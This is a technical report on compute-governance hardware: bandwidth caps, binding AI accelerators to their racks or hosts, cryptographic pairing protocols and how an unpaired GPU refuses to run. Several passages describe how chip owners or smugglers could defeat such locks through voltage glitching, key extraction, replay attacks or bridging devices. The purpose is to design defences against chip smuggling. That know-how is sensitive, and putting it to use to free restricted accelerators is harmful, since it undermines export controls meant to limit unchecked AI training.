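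Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, compare the bandwidth a pod of chips needs for training and for answering questions. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained mostly with pods of 128 H100s. At two bytes per gradient, each pod has to send about 810 GB per training step and receive as much. A step takes 6.2 seconds, so the pod needs about 131 GB per second in each direction. For answering questions, they estimate that the same pod reads at most 40,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 KB per second, about 1.5 million times less than training needs.

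A limit within this gap should block training without affecting ordinary use, but newer training methods narrow the gap because they need much less communication. In DiLoCo, for example, each pod takes many steps on its own before sharing its results. Scher and Thiergart assume that such methods could make exchanges 100 times less frequent and that compression could make each one 100 times smaller. Training would then need only 13.1 MB per second. They therefore suggest a limit of 125 KB per second, which would still slow such training about a hundredfold.

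Under their bandwidth limit, loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart propose occasional periods of high bandwidth, perhaps once every 48 hours. Someone could use those periods to exchange gradients, but at 6.2 seconds per step, the pods would run nearly 28,000 training steps between exchanges. The DiLoCo experiments they cite went up to 500 steps between exchanges, on models with about a billion parameters or fewer. This loophole therefore doesn't look serious yet, but it could become serious.

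A fixed set's bandwidth limit affects which training methods it can stop. Ansari describes a fixed set that allows just under 1 GB per second outside the pod. On Scher and Thiergart's assumptions, this would be about 75 times what communication-saving training needs, so it would stop only older methods. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts modest near-term benefits from fixed sets and warns that better distributed training may quickly erode them.

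Under any of these limits, a GPU outside its fixed set can still compute, so a ban on running would be much harsher. A Rubin GPU with 288 GB of memory could hold a model of roughly 250 billion parameters at one byte each, with some room left for working data. A smuggler who sells GPUs to people who want to run existing models rather than train new ones would therefore lose little. Preventing this requires binding, which makes the chip stop working when it leaves its group.

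Scher and Thiergart's version would do even less about relocation. They put the limit in the data center's networking equipment, with inspectors and cameras to make sure nobody bypasses it. They rate this as highly feasible within two years, but the limit stops applying to an accelerator once it leaves the building. Only a limit enforced by the chip itself, as O'Gara and colleagues describe, can still apply after the chip is moved.

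O'Gara and colleagues also discuss an adjustable cap, which would let a chip connect to any other authenticated chips up to a set number. A regulator could raise the cap for a trusted operator. Because no chip would have a fixed partner, repairs would be easy, but the cap would do nothing about relocation, since a thief could still connect 72 stolen GPUs under a cap of 72.

An attacker could also get around fixed sets and caps by compromising a few devices. O'Gara and colleagues point out that these devices could serve as a bridge to pass averaged gradients between pods that are supposed to be separate. One successful hardware attack can therefore free hundreds of chips from the restriction. With binding, the attacker has to defeat the check on each accelerator, unless they extract a host's key, which would work for every accelerator enrolled with that host.

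### Forming a cluster with encryption

Enforcing a group of this kind requires controlling which chips can exchange data. This is difficult because a network card or switch detects only the devices directly connected to it, not the layout of the whole cluster. Petrie and Aarne propose that each accelerator's guarantee processor encrypt everything the accelerator sends and decrypt everything it receives. A device on the same network could not read the data without the right key.

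Suppose that accelerator A has to send data to B and C. The protocol has seven steps:

1. The operator declares a map of the cluster, showing which devices will send data to which. Every device on it has a unique ID.
2. A's guarantee processor reads the map and lists the devices that A has to send to, B and C.
3. It obtains their public keys. In the approval variant, it asks an outside governance system for permission, and the system returns an approval certificate along with the keys. The permission can include limits on time or bandwidth. In the local-lookup variant, the guarantee processor finds the keys in a table stored on site.
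4. It generates a random session key, a temporary key for fast encryption, and loads it into the circuit that encrypts A's outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key twice, once with B's public key and once with C's, and sends each of them its copy.
6. B and C decrypt their copies with their own secret keys. They can also check that A has approval to communicate with them.
7. They load A's session key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data, and A can start sending.

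Every other sender does the same with its own session key. Network switches that perform calculations on passing data also have to take part, because they need to decrypt the data first.

Step 3 determines whether this restricts anyone. If the local table contains every GPU the manufacturer has ever made, the encryption protects the data, but any of those GPUs can join any cluster. If the table contains only the original members, the cluster's membership is fixed. Local lookup works without an outside connection and gives a regulator no information. But if a GPU goes missing, the others will keep accepting it until someone updates their tables.

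The approval variant is more flexible, because the governance system can refuse a GPU that its owner has reported stolen and admit a replacement the same day. But operators have to reveal how they configure their clusters, and they can't form a new one while the system is unreachable. Neither variant binds a GPU completely, because a GPU that receives no session keys can still compute alone. To prevent this, the designer would have to add a rule that the GPU stops if it finds no approved partner.

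Petrie and Aarne use one session key per sender because AI workloads often send the same data to many devices. But an attacker who breaks into one recipient also gets the sender's session key, and can then read the sender's traffic to other devices or forge messages from the sender. They suggest that each device occasionally use its secret key to sign a digest of what it has sent, which would expose forgeries.

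They also estimate how much computation the encryption would take on an H100. They allow about 75 operations per byte, 50 for the encryption and 25 for checking that nobody has altered the data, and compare this with the H100's 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second.

| Encrypted traffic | Bandwidth | Share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, between GPUs | 900 GB/s | About 3% |
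| Memory | 3,000 GB/s | About 11% |
| PCIe, to the rest of the server | 128 GB/s | About 0.5% |

The paper's printed formula for PCIe repeats the memory bandwidth of 3,000 GB/s, which would give 11 percent again. Using 128 GB/s, the PCIe bandwidth the paper gives elsewhere, produces the stated 0.5 percent.

These are order-of-magnitude estimates. Dedicated circuits would probably do the work more efficiently, and the H100 already has them for PCIe traffic. For a fixed set, the NVLink figure matters most. In a cluster of 576 GPUs, 3 percent equals about 17 GPUs. That overhead is noticeable, but operators may accept it to protect their models from theft. A plain binding avoids nearly all of it because it needs only an occasional signature.

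### Which target suits which goal

The best target depends mainly on whether the likely smuggler is an outsider or the owner.

Cluster binding with an approved list is probably the best choice for a large operator guarding against outsiders, such as thieves and dishonest technicians. It catches anything that leaves the site and barely affects repairs. The operator has no reason to give a thief a copy of the key, so having backup copies is an advantage. An owner with a few machines could use server binding with a soldered keyholder, mainly to make loose modules hard to sell.

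Regulators writing export rules have to assume that the owner might be the smuggler. That makes cluster binding a poor choice, because the owner runs the network, the management server and the backups. Rack binding with a quorum spread over many trays looks much better, because there is no single key to copy or part to carry off, and the owner has to move most of a liquid-cooled rack to keep the accelerators useful. The quorum also tolerates two absent trays, so it shouldn't cause many stoppages. The main objection is complexity, since each GPU needs a list of neighbours that someone trustworthy has to keep current, and nobody has shown that this works at scale.

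If the goal is to prevent large training runs and the chips' location doesn't matter, a fixed set is the better tool. It leaves the chips usable for other work. But its limits will need revising as training methods improve, whereas a binding doesn't depend on how people train models.

Board binding is too weak to use alone, but in a Vera Rubin rack it could be worth adding to rack binding, because it makes desoldering less attractive and hinders almost no routine repairs. Older eight-GPU servers are harder to protect because they usually have no rack-wide connection like the NVL72's. The server is therefore the largest host with an obvious place for a key, and binding can protect only against the removal of parts from the server.

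## Pair the accelerator with its host, step by step

If a designer chooses rack binding and puts the host's key in a chip soldered into a switch tray, the GPU still needs a way to recognise that chip. Nobody seems to have published a protocol for doing this with AI accelerators, so the one below is an illustration built from standard cryptographic parts. It uses a single keyholder to keep the messages short. A quorum design would repeat the exchange with each neighbour.

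### One pairing, from the factory to a running machine

Let A be the accelerator, H the chip that holds the host's key, and T the authority that approves pairings, such as a regulator.

Pairing starts in the factory. A and H each generate a key pair, (skA, pkA) and (skH, pkH), and their manufacturers sign a certificate for each public key. A's manufacturer also writes the authority's public key, pkT, into one-time fuses on A, so that an owner can't replace it with their own key and approve any pairing they like.

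Enrolment happens after installation. A and H exchange certificates over the rack's internal links, and then four messages follow:

1. T → A and H: n
2. A → T: Sign(skA, "enrol", n, pkH)
3. H → T: Sign(skH, "enrol", n, pkA)
4. T → A: B = (pkA, pkH, c), together with Sign(skT, B)

The number n is a nonce, a random number that a protocol uses only once. It lets the authority check that both signatures are new, so an owner can't reuse an old signature to enrol a GPU with a host they no longer have. A and H also sign each other's public keys, which confirms that they agree on the pairing.

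B is the binding record. The authority's signature stops owners from writing records themselves, and because B contains pkA, they can't copy one GPU's record into another.

The last item in the record, c, is a counter. As with firmware rollback protection, A rejects any record with a lower counter than its current one. Suppose the authority enrols A with rack 1 under record 1, then with rack 2 under record 2 after a lawful transfer. A smuggler who buys rack 1's old switch tray as scrap might try to reload record 1, since its signature is still valid. A rejects it because 1 is lower than 2. A chip can keep this counter in fuses by burning one for each change, so 32 fuses would allow 32 changes.

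None of this information is secret. A can keep B in ordinary rewritable memory if it rechecks the authority's signature and the counter at every start. Only pkT and c, a few hundred bits in total, need storage that the owner can't alter.

At each start, A and H exchange two messages:

1. A → H: r, X
2. H → A: Y, s = Sign(skH, "start", r, X, Y)

A then checks the signature with the pkH in its record and continues only if the check succeeds.

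The nonce r prevents replay, the reuse of a recorded reply, unless A repeats an old nonce. The *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), published by the industry association DMTF, is the main standard for authentication between computer components. It suggests building a nonce from at least 64 random bits. At each start, an owner with a million recorded replies would then have about a 5 in 100 trillion chance that one of them matches the new nonce. Restarting A every second for a year would raise the chance of at least one match to about 2 in a million.

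These odds depend on A's random number generator working properly. If an attacker can make it repeat numbers, perhaps by disturbing the supply voltage, the attacker can reuse old recordings. DMTF lets designers add a counter to the random number, which prevents exact repeats. A counter alone would be a poor nonce, though, because the owner could predict its future values and collect the replies in advance.

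The label "start" also prevents a GPU from using H's replies to customers to start up. H should answer start requests only over the rack's internal links, but it may also prove its identity to customers over the internet. If H signed bare nonces in both cases, a GPU in another country could send its nonce to H as a customer's request and get back a valid reply.

X and Y let A and H agree on a session key without ever sending it. In the classic method, Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a prime number p and a base g are public. A picks a secret number a and sends X, the remainder when g^a is divided by p. H picks a secret number h and sends Y, computed from g^h in the same way. A then raises Y to the power a, H raises X to the power h, and both take the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and h = 15, X is 8, Y is 19, and both get 2. Real systems use numbers so large that an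 eavesdropper can't work out a or h from X or Y.

A and H hash this shared result together with r to get the session key, K. Because H signs X and Y, a device between them can't get the key by substituting its own values.

While the machine is running, H sends a short renewal message at regular intervals:

- H → A: i, MAC(K, i)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a checksum that only someone with K can compute, and it takes far less computation than a signature. The number i rises by one with each message, so an old message can't pass for a new one. If the host sends A a message every 30 seconds and A stops after missing four, A can run for about two minutes without its host. A one-hour limit would work just as well against smuggling, because nobody can move an accelerator abroad and install it that quickly.

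Renewal prevents someone from connecting A to the right host at startup and then switching the cable to another machine. But a device wired between A and H could pass on the renewal messages and replace everything else. *Hardware device binding and mutual authentication* (2014), a patent from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes this attack. It proposes protecting all traffic between the two devices with the session key, so that every message also confirms the binding.

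Applied to A, this means A would accept only work encrypted under K, so a machine without K could not give it any. H would have to handle the traffic itself, which a switch chip could do but a small management controller could not. The encryption would also use some computing power, as it does in a fixed set.

The same patent suggests two kinds of renewal. In a major cycle, the devices repeat the whole authentication. In the more frequent minor cycles, they only exchange a new key, because the existing channel already proves their identities. Since the keys change often, the channel can use a weaker cipher that takes fewer resources.

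### Who decides, and who holds the key

Putting the check in the GPU's driver, the software on the server's CPU that sends work to the GPU, would be much easier than building it into the GPU. But the owner controls the driver and could delete the check.

Letting H decide has a similar flaw. H could verify everything correctly, but its verdict would have to reach A as a message or a voltage on a wire, and a thief could build a board that always sends "yes". A signature on A's own nonce is much harder to imitate, but this helps only if A verifies it.

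Ideally, the result never leaves A's main chip. Petrie and Aarne point out that signals inside the main chip are much harder for an attacker to modify. They also see an advantage in putting the checking circuit on the same mask, the template from which the factory prints the chip, because every chip then comes with it and no one can divert GPUs before the factory adds a separate component.

H's secret key, skH, has to stay behind when someone removes A, or A will run anywhere. The designer should solder H into a heavy part of the rack. H should also generate skH internally and have no export command, so that nobody can carry off a copy of the key. An operator who wants a spare would need a second keyholder with its own key, which the authority would have to enrol separately.

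### Three strengths of tie

The weakest tie is a matching serial number. A reads a number from H and compares it with the one stored in A's own memory. This costs almost nothing and catches honest mistakes, such as a technician putting a tray in the wrong rack. But H sends the same number every time, so anyone who has seen it once can program a cheap microcontroller to repeat it.

When the host signs its replies with a key, as in the protocol above, past replies don't help a thief. A thief without H would probably attack A instead. The cryptographic check ends in a single yes-or-no decision inside A, and someone with laboratory equipment might be able to flip it, for example by briefly dropping the voltage just as A compares the values.

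A derived working key removes that decision. A holds one secret, uA, and H holds another, uH. A can compute the working key W = Hash(uA, uH) only when H supplies uH. The manufacturer uses W to encrypt some firmware that A needs. With the wrong host, A gets the wrong key and the firmware decrypts to nonsense, so an attacker who forces A to continue still doesn't have the firmware.

This is stronger against a thief who steals only the accelerator, but its advantage is less clear against an owner, who has a lawful pair to experiment on. W is the same at every start, so an owner who extracts it once no longer needs H. The secret uH also has to cross the connector, where the owner could record it unless the link is encrypted. Recording signatures, by contrast, does not help the owner.

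| Tie | What H supplies | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | The same number every time | Copy the number |
| Host signature | A signature on a new nonce | Force A's check to succeed |
| Derived working key | A secret that completes the key | Extract the key or the decrypted firmware while H is still present |

A derived key also makes repairs harder. After a host fails, a signature-based binding needs only a new record, but with a derived key the authority would also have to provide the firmware encrypted for the new pair. A quorum is still possible through secret sharing, which can split a secret into eight pieces so that any six recover it.

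For governed chips, the best design probably combines a signature with a derived key. A would first verify H's signature and agree on a session key, and H would then send uH encrypted under that key. An attacker would have to defeat the signature check and also obtain the missing secret. If designers can use only one, the signature is better because it handles repairs and quorums more easily, and an attacker who breaks the accelerator learns nothing about its host's key.

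### Making the structure part of the key

All of these ties rely on a chip in the host that stores a secret or a number. Sandia's 2013 patent, *Hardware device to physical structure binding and authentication*, takes the second secret from a physical object instead. It combines a PUF inside a device with another PUF in the structure around it. The structure could be strain-sensitive tape, a fastener, a coating with embedded particles, or insulating material with printed conductive traces. One suggested use is checking that nobody has opened a container of nuclear material.

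At enrolment, the device measures both PUFs, combines the results and uses them to generate a key pair. It publishes the public key and erases the secret one. Later, a checking party encrypts a random number with the public key and sends it to the device. The device must measure both PUFs again to regenerate the secret key and decrypt the number. If someone has replaced or damaged the structure, the measurement changes and the device can't decrypt the number.

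But PUF measurements are noisy, and a key with even one wrong bit is useless. The device corrects the noise using helper data, which it can store openly. Suppose the original measurement is 101101, and the device picks the codeword 111000, which repeats the bits 1 and 0 three times each. The helper data are the exclusive-or of the two, 101101 ⊕ 111000 = 010101, which has a 1 where their bits differ and a 0 where they match.

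If a later measurement gives 100101, with one wrong bit, the device computes 100101 ⊕ 010101 = 110000. A majority vote in each group of three bits restores the codeword, 111000. XORing the codeword with the helper data gives 101101, the original measurement.

Sandia's example works the same way with more bits. The combined PUF value has 2,474 bits. The device uses the first 179 to generate a 255-bit codeword, then repeats the codeword nine times to mask the remaining 2,295 bits, which have the same length. A hash of those 2,295 PUF bits gives a 128-bit seed for the keys.

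Using two PUFs can make the noise noticeably worse. Suppose each bit of a PUF has a 10 percent chance of being wrong each time it is measured. The vote over nine copies then gives the wrong bit about 0.09 percent of the time, which leaves an average of 0.2 errors in the 255 bits. A standard error-correcting code of this size corrects up to ten errors, so the key is practically always correct.

If the device combines two such PUFs using exclusive-or, each combined bit is wrong 18 percent of the time. After the vote, an average of about three errors remain, and roughly one start in 2,000 has more than ten. A rack of 72 GPUs would have such a failure about once every 30 starts. A second measurement would often succeed, unless the cause was ageing or temperature. Sandia also describes a version that corrects the noise before combining the values, which seems the better choice here.

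As described, the device only proves the binding to an outside party and would keep working without the structure. But the patent also claims a version that encrypts the device's internal memory with a key derived from the two PUFs. If that memory held firmware the accelerator needs, that key would be a derived working key.

For an accelerator, the obvious structure is its circuit board, which is insulating material printed with copper traces. The traces on two boards of the same design differ slightly in width and thickness, which affects their resistance and how they reflect an electrical pulse. In principle, a GPU could measure some of these traces through its own pins. The board would then act as the key, and there would be no separate chip to unplug.

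No test of this idea on an AI accelerator seems to be public, and heat could be a serious problem. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4 percent per degree Celsius, so warming a board by 40 degrees raises the resistance of its traces by about 16 percent, which could easily hide the differences between boards. Comparing traces with one another would cancel much of this effect. Even if the method worked, it would mainly strengthen the binding to the board, because a GPU can't measure a rack's steel frame through its pins.

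### Binding two chips through their PUFs

Sandia's 2014 patent describes how to bind two active devices to each other, which is closer to the case of A and H. The devices have PUF values R1 and R2. At enrolment, the first device encrypts R1 with the second device's public key and sends it to the second, which then publishes R1 ⊕ R2. If R1 is 1011 and R2 is 0110, it publishes 1101.

At each start, the first device measures R1 again and computes 1011 ⊕ 1101 = 0110, which is R2. The second device recovers R1 in the same way. An outsider who has only the published value cannot work out R1 or R2. Each device then sends the other a hash that only someone who knows both values could compute, and they agree on a session key. This needs no slow public-key operations after enrolment, so it would suit small, cheap chips.

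For governed accelerators, however, it has a serious disadvantage compared with signatures. Suppose a switch chip uses the same PUF value with all 72 GPUs in a rack. An owner who extracts R1 from one GPU can use the published values to work out the switch chip's secret, and then those of the other 71 GPUs. With signatures, the same attack would reveal only pkH, which is already public. The patent notes that devices can learn one another's values through a shared neighbour, and offers a separate PUF for each link as an alternative.

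The printed message sequence has another weakness. Each device computes its hash from a nonce that it generated itself, so the recipient can't tell whether the message is new. A recording of H would pass A's first check. The replay would still fail without the new session key, which a recording alone doesn't reveal, but a binding that copied only the first check would be open to replay. The simple fix is for each device to hash the nonce it receives from the other.

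These weaknesses partly reflect Sandia's goal, which was to protect a system's owner from an adversary who swaps in a subverted lookalike part. Distance didn't matter for that goal, and *Hardware device binding and mutual authentication* even suggests binding devices in different places over the internet. For governed chips, the owner may be the adversary, and the design has to rule out a connection to a distant host, for instance by timing the replies.

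### What existing standards cover

Most of the messages in the pairing protocol already have a standard form in SPDM, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC have adopted as *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). In SPDM, the Requester sends a unique challenge and the Responder signs it. Other messages set up and change session keys, and check that the other side is still there.

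SPDM also has an option that closely resembles enrolment, in which a vendor installs the Responder's public key directly in the Requester, for example during manufacturing, instead of relying on certificates. The standard mentions environments in which two specific devices can communicate only with each other, but leaves their security to the designers.

A claim that a product supports SPDM doesn't guarantee that the product can prove its identity, because nearly all of the protocol's requests are optional. DMTF requires only the requests for finding out the other side's version and capabilities, agreeing on algorithms, and asking again after a delay.

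The Trusted Computing Group, another industry association, publishes a standard called DICE that ties a device's identity to its firmware in layers. At power-on, the hardware combines a secret unique to the device with a hash of the first firmware it loads, and derives a new secret from them. That firmware then does the same for the next layer. If someone changes the firmware at one layer, the secrets from that layer upwards change too.

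For example, one certificate in NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware. The next certificate contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the key for the last certificate signs the card's reports. In a binding, this would let A check that H was running approved firmware, which matters because modified firmware could sign start requests from anywhere.

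With layered identities, a routine firmware update can change the last key in the chain. If A's record contained that key, A would no longer recognize H after such an update. The record should instead contain H's hardware identity key, which DMTF requires to stay the same across firmware versions, and A should use it to check the certificates for the newer keys.

A platform certificate, also defined by the Trusted Computing Group, is a list of a computer's components, usually signed by the company that assembled it. A buyer can compare the list with the machine that arrives and notice a swapped part. The certificate would also be useful evidence for the authority at enrolment. But it only records the components, so a GPU on the list will run just as well in another machine.

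### What is missing before a GPU would refuse a strange host

The Vera Rubin rack already has some parts needed for rack binding. NVIDIA lists SPDM-based attestation for its NVLink 6 switch chip and its ConnectX-9 network card. The switch chip sits in a switch tray, so it could hold the host's key. The ConnectX-9 has a factory certificate in write-protected memory and, according to NVIDIA, spare slots for customers' own certificates. An authority could perhaps use one of these slots to certify a host.

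NVIDIA's documentation defines attestation as a host verifying a device, whereas binding needs the device to verify the host. An earlier edition (NVIDIA, 2025) lists the SPDM commands that NVIDIA's network devices support, which include requests for certificates, a challenge and firmware measurements, but no key exchange. These devices therefore appear able to prove their identity but unable to use SPDM to set up the session that would keep that proof current.

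GPU attestation runs in the same direction, if a user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum is right. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the user writes that on Hopper GPUs such as the H100, the driver requests signed measurements from a processor on the GPU through libspdm, DMTF's freely available implementation of SPDM. The requesting code would therefore be on the server's side, and the GPU would only respond.

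The results describe only the GPU and its software. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes checks that the certificate matches the report, that the reference values for the driver and GPU firmware have valid signatures, and that the GPU is from a supported generation.

Intel's Trust Authority service comes closer to checking a pair, because it can verify a protected virtual machine (a software-defined computer whose memory is hidden from the cloud provider) and NVIDIA GPUs in one procedure. Intel (2026) lists support for the H100 and the newer B200. But the service reports the result to an outside party, such as a customer deciding whether to send confidential data. If the check fails, the customer can withhold the data, but anyone else can still use the GPU.

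| Step | What exists | What a binding would add |
|---|---|---|
| Keys at manufacture | Device keys and certificates | The authority's public key in the GPU |
| Enrolment | SPDM's preinstalled public keys, platform certificates | A signed binding record and a counter in the GPU |
| Check at start | The server challenges the GPU | The GPU challenges its host |
| Session and renewal | Optional SPDM messages | A rule that the GPU accepts work only during a valid session |
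| Failed check | The customer withholds data | The GPU refuses to run |

The most important missing piece is therefore a GPU that challenges its host and acts on the answer. This doesn't require a new protocol, because SPDM allows a device to be both Requester and Responder and supports mutual authentication. DMTF's *libspdm* already covers the current version of the standard. NVIDIA would have to add the Requester role to the GPU's firmware, give it a way to communicate with the keyholder, and specify what happens when the check fails.

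Some of this might be possible through a firmware update, as with the firmware-based operating licences proposed in 2024. The counter may be harder to add, because it needs spare fuses or protected memory that the firmware can still write to after the GPU leaves the factory. NVIDIA doesn't seem to have published whether current GPUs have enough of either.

If the check needs new circuits, it will take much longer to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add hardware changes to all leading accelerator designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation is no longer useful for frontier development. That totals 3.7 to 7.9 years. Smugglers would have unbound chips to trade for even longer. The New Jersey group was dealing in A100s in 2025, five years after NVIDIA introduced them.

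## Decide how an unpaired accelerator refuses to run

An accelerator that gets no valid reply from its host can't determine the cause. A thief may have moved it to another rack, a switch tray may have crashed, or a recent firmware update may contain a bug. The response therefore has to make a relocated accelerator nearly worthless without seriously harming an honest owner whose equipment has failed.

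### From a warning to permanent disablement

The mildest response is for the accelerator to log the failed check and keep running. A smuggler can ignore a log, so this is mainly useful in a trial period, when the designer wants to know how often false alarms happen before failed checks have any consequences. Nobody seems to have published a false-alarm rate for AI accelerators.

A stricter accelerator could slow down, cut its fast links to other GPUs, or stop computing until a check succeeds. The harshest option is for the accelerator to disable itself permanently by blowing fuses. To compare how disruptive these options are, suppose that 576 GPUs are training one model and save their progress every hour, and that the operator needs a day to clear a false alarm on one GPU.

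| Response | What a smuggler still gets | Cost of one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Logged warning | A normal GPU | A few minutes of a technician's time |
| A tenth of normal speed | A tenth of a GPU | About 520 GPU-hours for every hour that nobody notices |
| No fast links | A GPU that can run existing models alone | About 290 GPU-hours |
| Full stop | Nothing, unless they defeat the lock | About 310 GPU-hours |
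| Permanent disablement | Scrap | About 290 GPU-hours and a GPU worth about $35,000 |

GPUs that train a model together all wait for the slowest one after every step. One GPU running at a tenth of its normal speed slows the other 575 to the same pace, which wastes nine-tenths of the cluster's capacity. If the GPU stops entirely, the operator replaces it with a spare and restarts the run from the last save. The restart loses half an hour of work on average, or 288 GPU-hours, and the stopped GPU sits idle for another 24 hours. The $35,000 is an eighth of the price per server in Greg Lui's order.

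So slowing an unpaired accelerator can harm an honest owner more than stopping it. Slowing does less harm in a cluster that answers users' questions, because the operator can send the work to other GPUs.

If each GPU has one false alarm every ten years, this cluster has about 58 a year. Full stops would then waste about 0.4 percent of its capacity, which most operators could tolerate. Permanent disablement would destroy about $2 million worth of GPUs a year, a tenth of the total. A bad update to the switch trays could also make every GPU fail its check at once, and permanent disablement would then destroy all $20 million worth.

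Permanent fuses tie some server processors to one vendor's machines, but burning a fuse to record a pairing is much safer than burning one when a check fails.

The best argument for permanently disabling the accelerator is that it limits how often an attacker can try to trick the check. Growing delays would provide much of the same protection. If the wait starts at one second and doubles after each failure, the twentieth failure in a row brings a wait of six days. The accelerator has to keep its count of failures when it loses power, and the authority that approves pairings needs a way to reset the count for an owner with a broken host.

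The accelerator should therefore probably stop completely until a check succeeds. If it loses its host during work, it could first warn the operator and allow some time to save. It shouldn't offer this grace period at start-up. If a GPU ran for an hour before it required its host, a thief could keep using it by restarting it every hour. If each restart took five minutes, the thief would lose only 8 percent of the GPU's time.

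### Refusing in firmware

The simplest place to enforce a refusal is the firmware that starts the chip. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, works this out for offline licensing, a version of the operating licence in which the chip needs no live connection to the regulator. The regulator signs a small file that names one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip then goes through these steps:

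1. Secure boot verifies the manufacturer's signature on the firmware.
2. The firmware looks for a stored licence. It checks the regulator's signature, that the licence names this chip, and that its number is higher than any the chip has used before.
3. If it finds none, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute.
4. Otherwise, it records the licence number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
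5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

A binding could use the same structure, with the host's signature taking the place of the licence in step 2.

The example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which is roughly a week of use at about 1.7 billion cycles per second. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track time closely. The design only has to switch a chip on or off, whatever the chip is computing, so Petrie expects the change to be simpler than the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021. Petrie roughly estimates three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. The paper describes a design and doesn't report a prototype.

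The design requires a chip that verifies its firmware, rejects old versions, and has permanent memory that an attacker can't easily rewrite. A chip without such memory could instead request fresh authorization at every start. Petrie rates three other features as less important: attestation that the chip has installed the new firmware and used up its licences, several usage meters that check one another, and packaging that reveals or resists tampering.

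NVIDIA's product brief for one version of the H100 suggests that the chip meets both requirements, but doesn't give the amount of free protected memory. Petrie guesses that there may be tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If a chip had 100 and burned one per licence, weekly licences would use them up in less than two years. For the fuses to last five years, each licence would have to run for at least two and a half weeks. Power cuts would use up fuses faster, because a chip loses the rest of its licence when it switches off and must burn another fuse for a new one when it restarts. A binding needs far fewer fuses, since it burns one only when the pairing changes.

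Firmware is also a single point of failure. An attacker with physical access might disturb the meter's wiring or disable the halt. Petrie argues that such attacks may need expensive equipment and may be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. A firmware flaw would be worse, because attackers could exploit it at almost no cost on every chip that still accepts the flawed version.

The H100 brief describes a device called the CEC that authenticates the GPU's firmware before letting the GPU start. If the CEC is a separate chip on the card, as the wording suggests, someone can desolder the GPU and leave the CEC behind. The GPU would then need its own check to detect that the CEC is missing.

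### Withholding something the chip needs

How well a derived working key enforces the refusal depends on what the designer encrypts with it. If all GPUs of the same model need the same firmware, one owner of a lawfully paired GPU could capture the decrypted copy and share it. Other buyers would still have to make their GPUs run it, but they wouldn't have to extract it themselves. Encrypting data unique to each GPU, such as its factory calibration settings, would be safer, though a skilled owner might be able to measure those settings again.

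The same concern applies to secrets used in the check. Suppose all accelerators and hosts of one type share a single secret, and a laboratory can extract it from one chip for $500,000, destroying the chip. The laboratory can then build imitation hosts for every accelerator of that type. The attack costs $50 per GPU if it is spread over 10,000 smuggled GPUs. If each GPU has its own secret, the attack costs $500,000 per GPU, far more than the GPU is worth.

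With public-key signatures, the host holds the secret, which makes it the better target. In a rack with one keyholder, a $500,000 extraction frees 72 GPUs at about $7,000 each, which could still be profitable. Besides unique secrets, rack binding therefore needs either a keyholder with stronger protection than any single GPU, or a quorum, so that one extracted key can't free the rack.

### Refusing in thousands of circuits

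Petrie's later design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, doesn't rely on a single decision. Its thousands of security blocks each control a small but necessary part of the chip's work. For example, a block might route data packets left or right depending on the first bit of their address, and the packets stop if the block doesn't have permission.

Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It generates a 128-bit random number, which the owner sends to the authorizer, and waits for a signed licence that matches this number. A valid licence raises the allowance, each operation lowers it, and at zero the block stops working. The authorizer's public key is built into the circuit, so the blocks in the main design hold no secret.

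To free a chip, an attacker has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic they control. Briefly disturbing the voltage might defeat one block but is unlikely to defeat thousands that check at random times. Rewiring the blocks with a focused ion beam, a tool for editing finished chips, would take thousands of precise cuts. According to the paper, the most common type of these tools is too coarse for the features on current AI chips. The design is meant to withstand a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. The paper's "ambitious" threat model covers a harder case, in which a government attacks the chips openly.

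The paper also suggests mixing several kinds of block, so that one flaw doesn't open them all. Some could use secret keys instead of public ones, in case quantum computers break the signatures. Each block that uses a secret key should have its own, so that reading one key doesn't unlock many other blocks.

False alarms could be a bigger problem than chip area, since 10,000 blocks would take up only about half a percent of an H100. If each block has a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, a chip with 10,000 blocks has about a 1 percent chance that at least one will fail. The paper acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop legitimate use, but says the usual methods for dealing with defective circuits should handle this. It reports no prototype, so neither the failure rate nor the resistance to attack has been tested.

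These blocks would need changes to work with a binding. A factory can build the authorizer's public key into every chip, but not the host's key, because nobody knows yet which host the chip will have. The blocks would have to read the host's key from the signed binding record and reject outdated records, so each block would need some permanent memory of its own.

The host would also have much more to sign. Seventy-two GPUs with 10,000 blocks each would send it 720,000 random numbers at start-up. A small security chip that produced 100 signatures per second would take two hours to sign them all. The host could instead sign one combined hash per GPU and give each block a short proof that the hash includes its number. This would be fast, but every block would need a hashing circuit.

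A simpler compromise is to check the host once, in the GPU's root of trust, and use the blocks only to make the resulting stop harder to bypass, but the root of trust would then be the weak point again.

### Making the host a condition of a licence

A binding and an operating licence fit together easily. The regulator adds the host's public key, pkH, to each licence:

L = (chip ID, pkH, licence number, allowance), with Sign(skT, L)

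The chip accepts the licence only if the host also signs the chip's random number. In effect, the licence is a binding record that expires. Each licence number must be higher than the last, which also prevents an owner from reloading an old pairing, so the chip doesn't need a separate counter. To approve a new host after a repair, the regulator puts that host's key in the next licence.

| Event | Local binding | Operating licence | Licence that names the host |
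|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | Stops at once | Runs until its licences run out | Stops at once |
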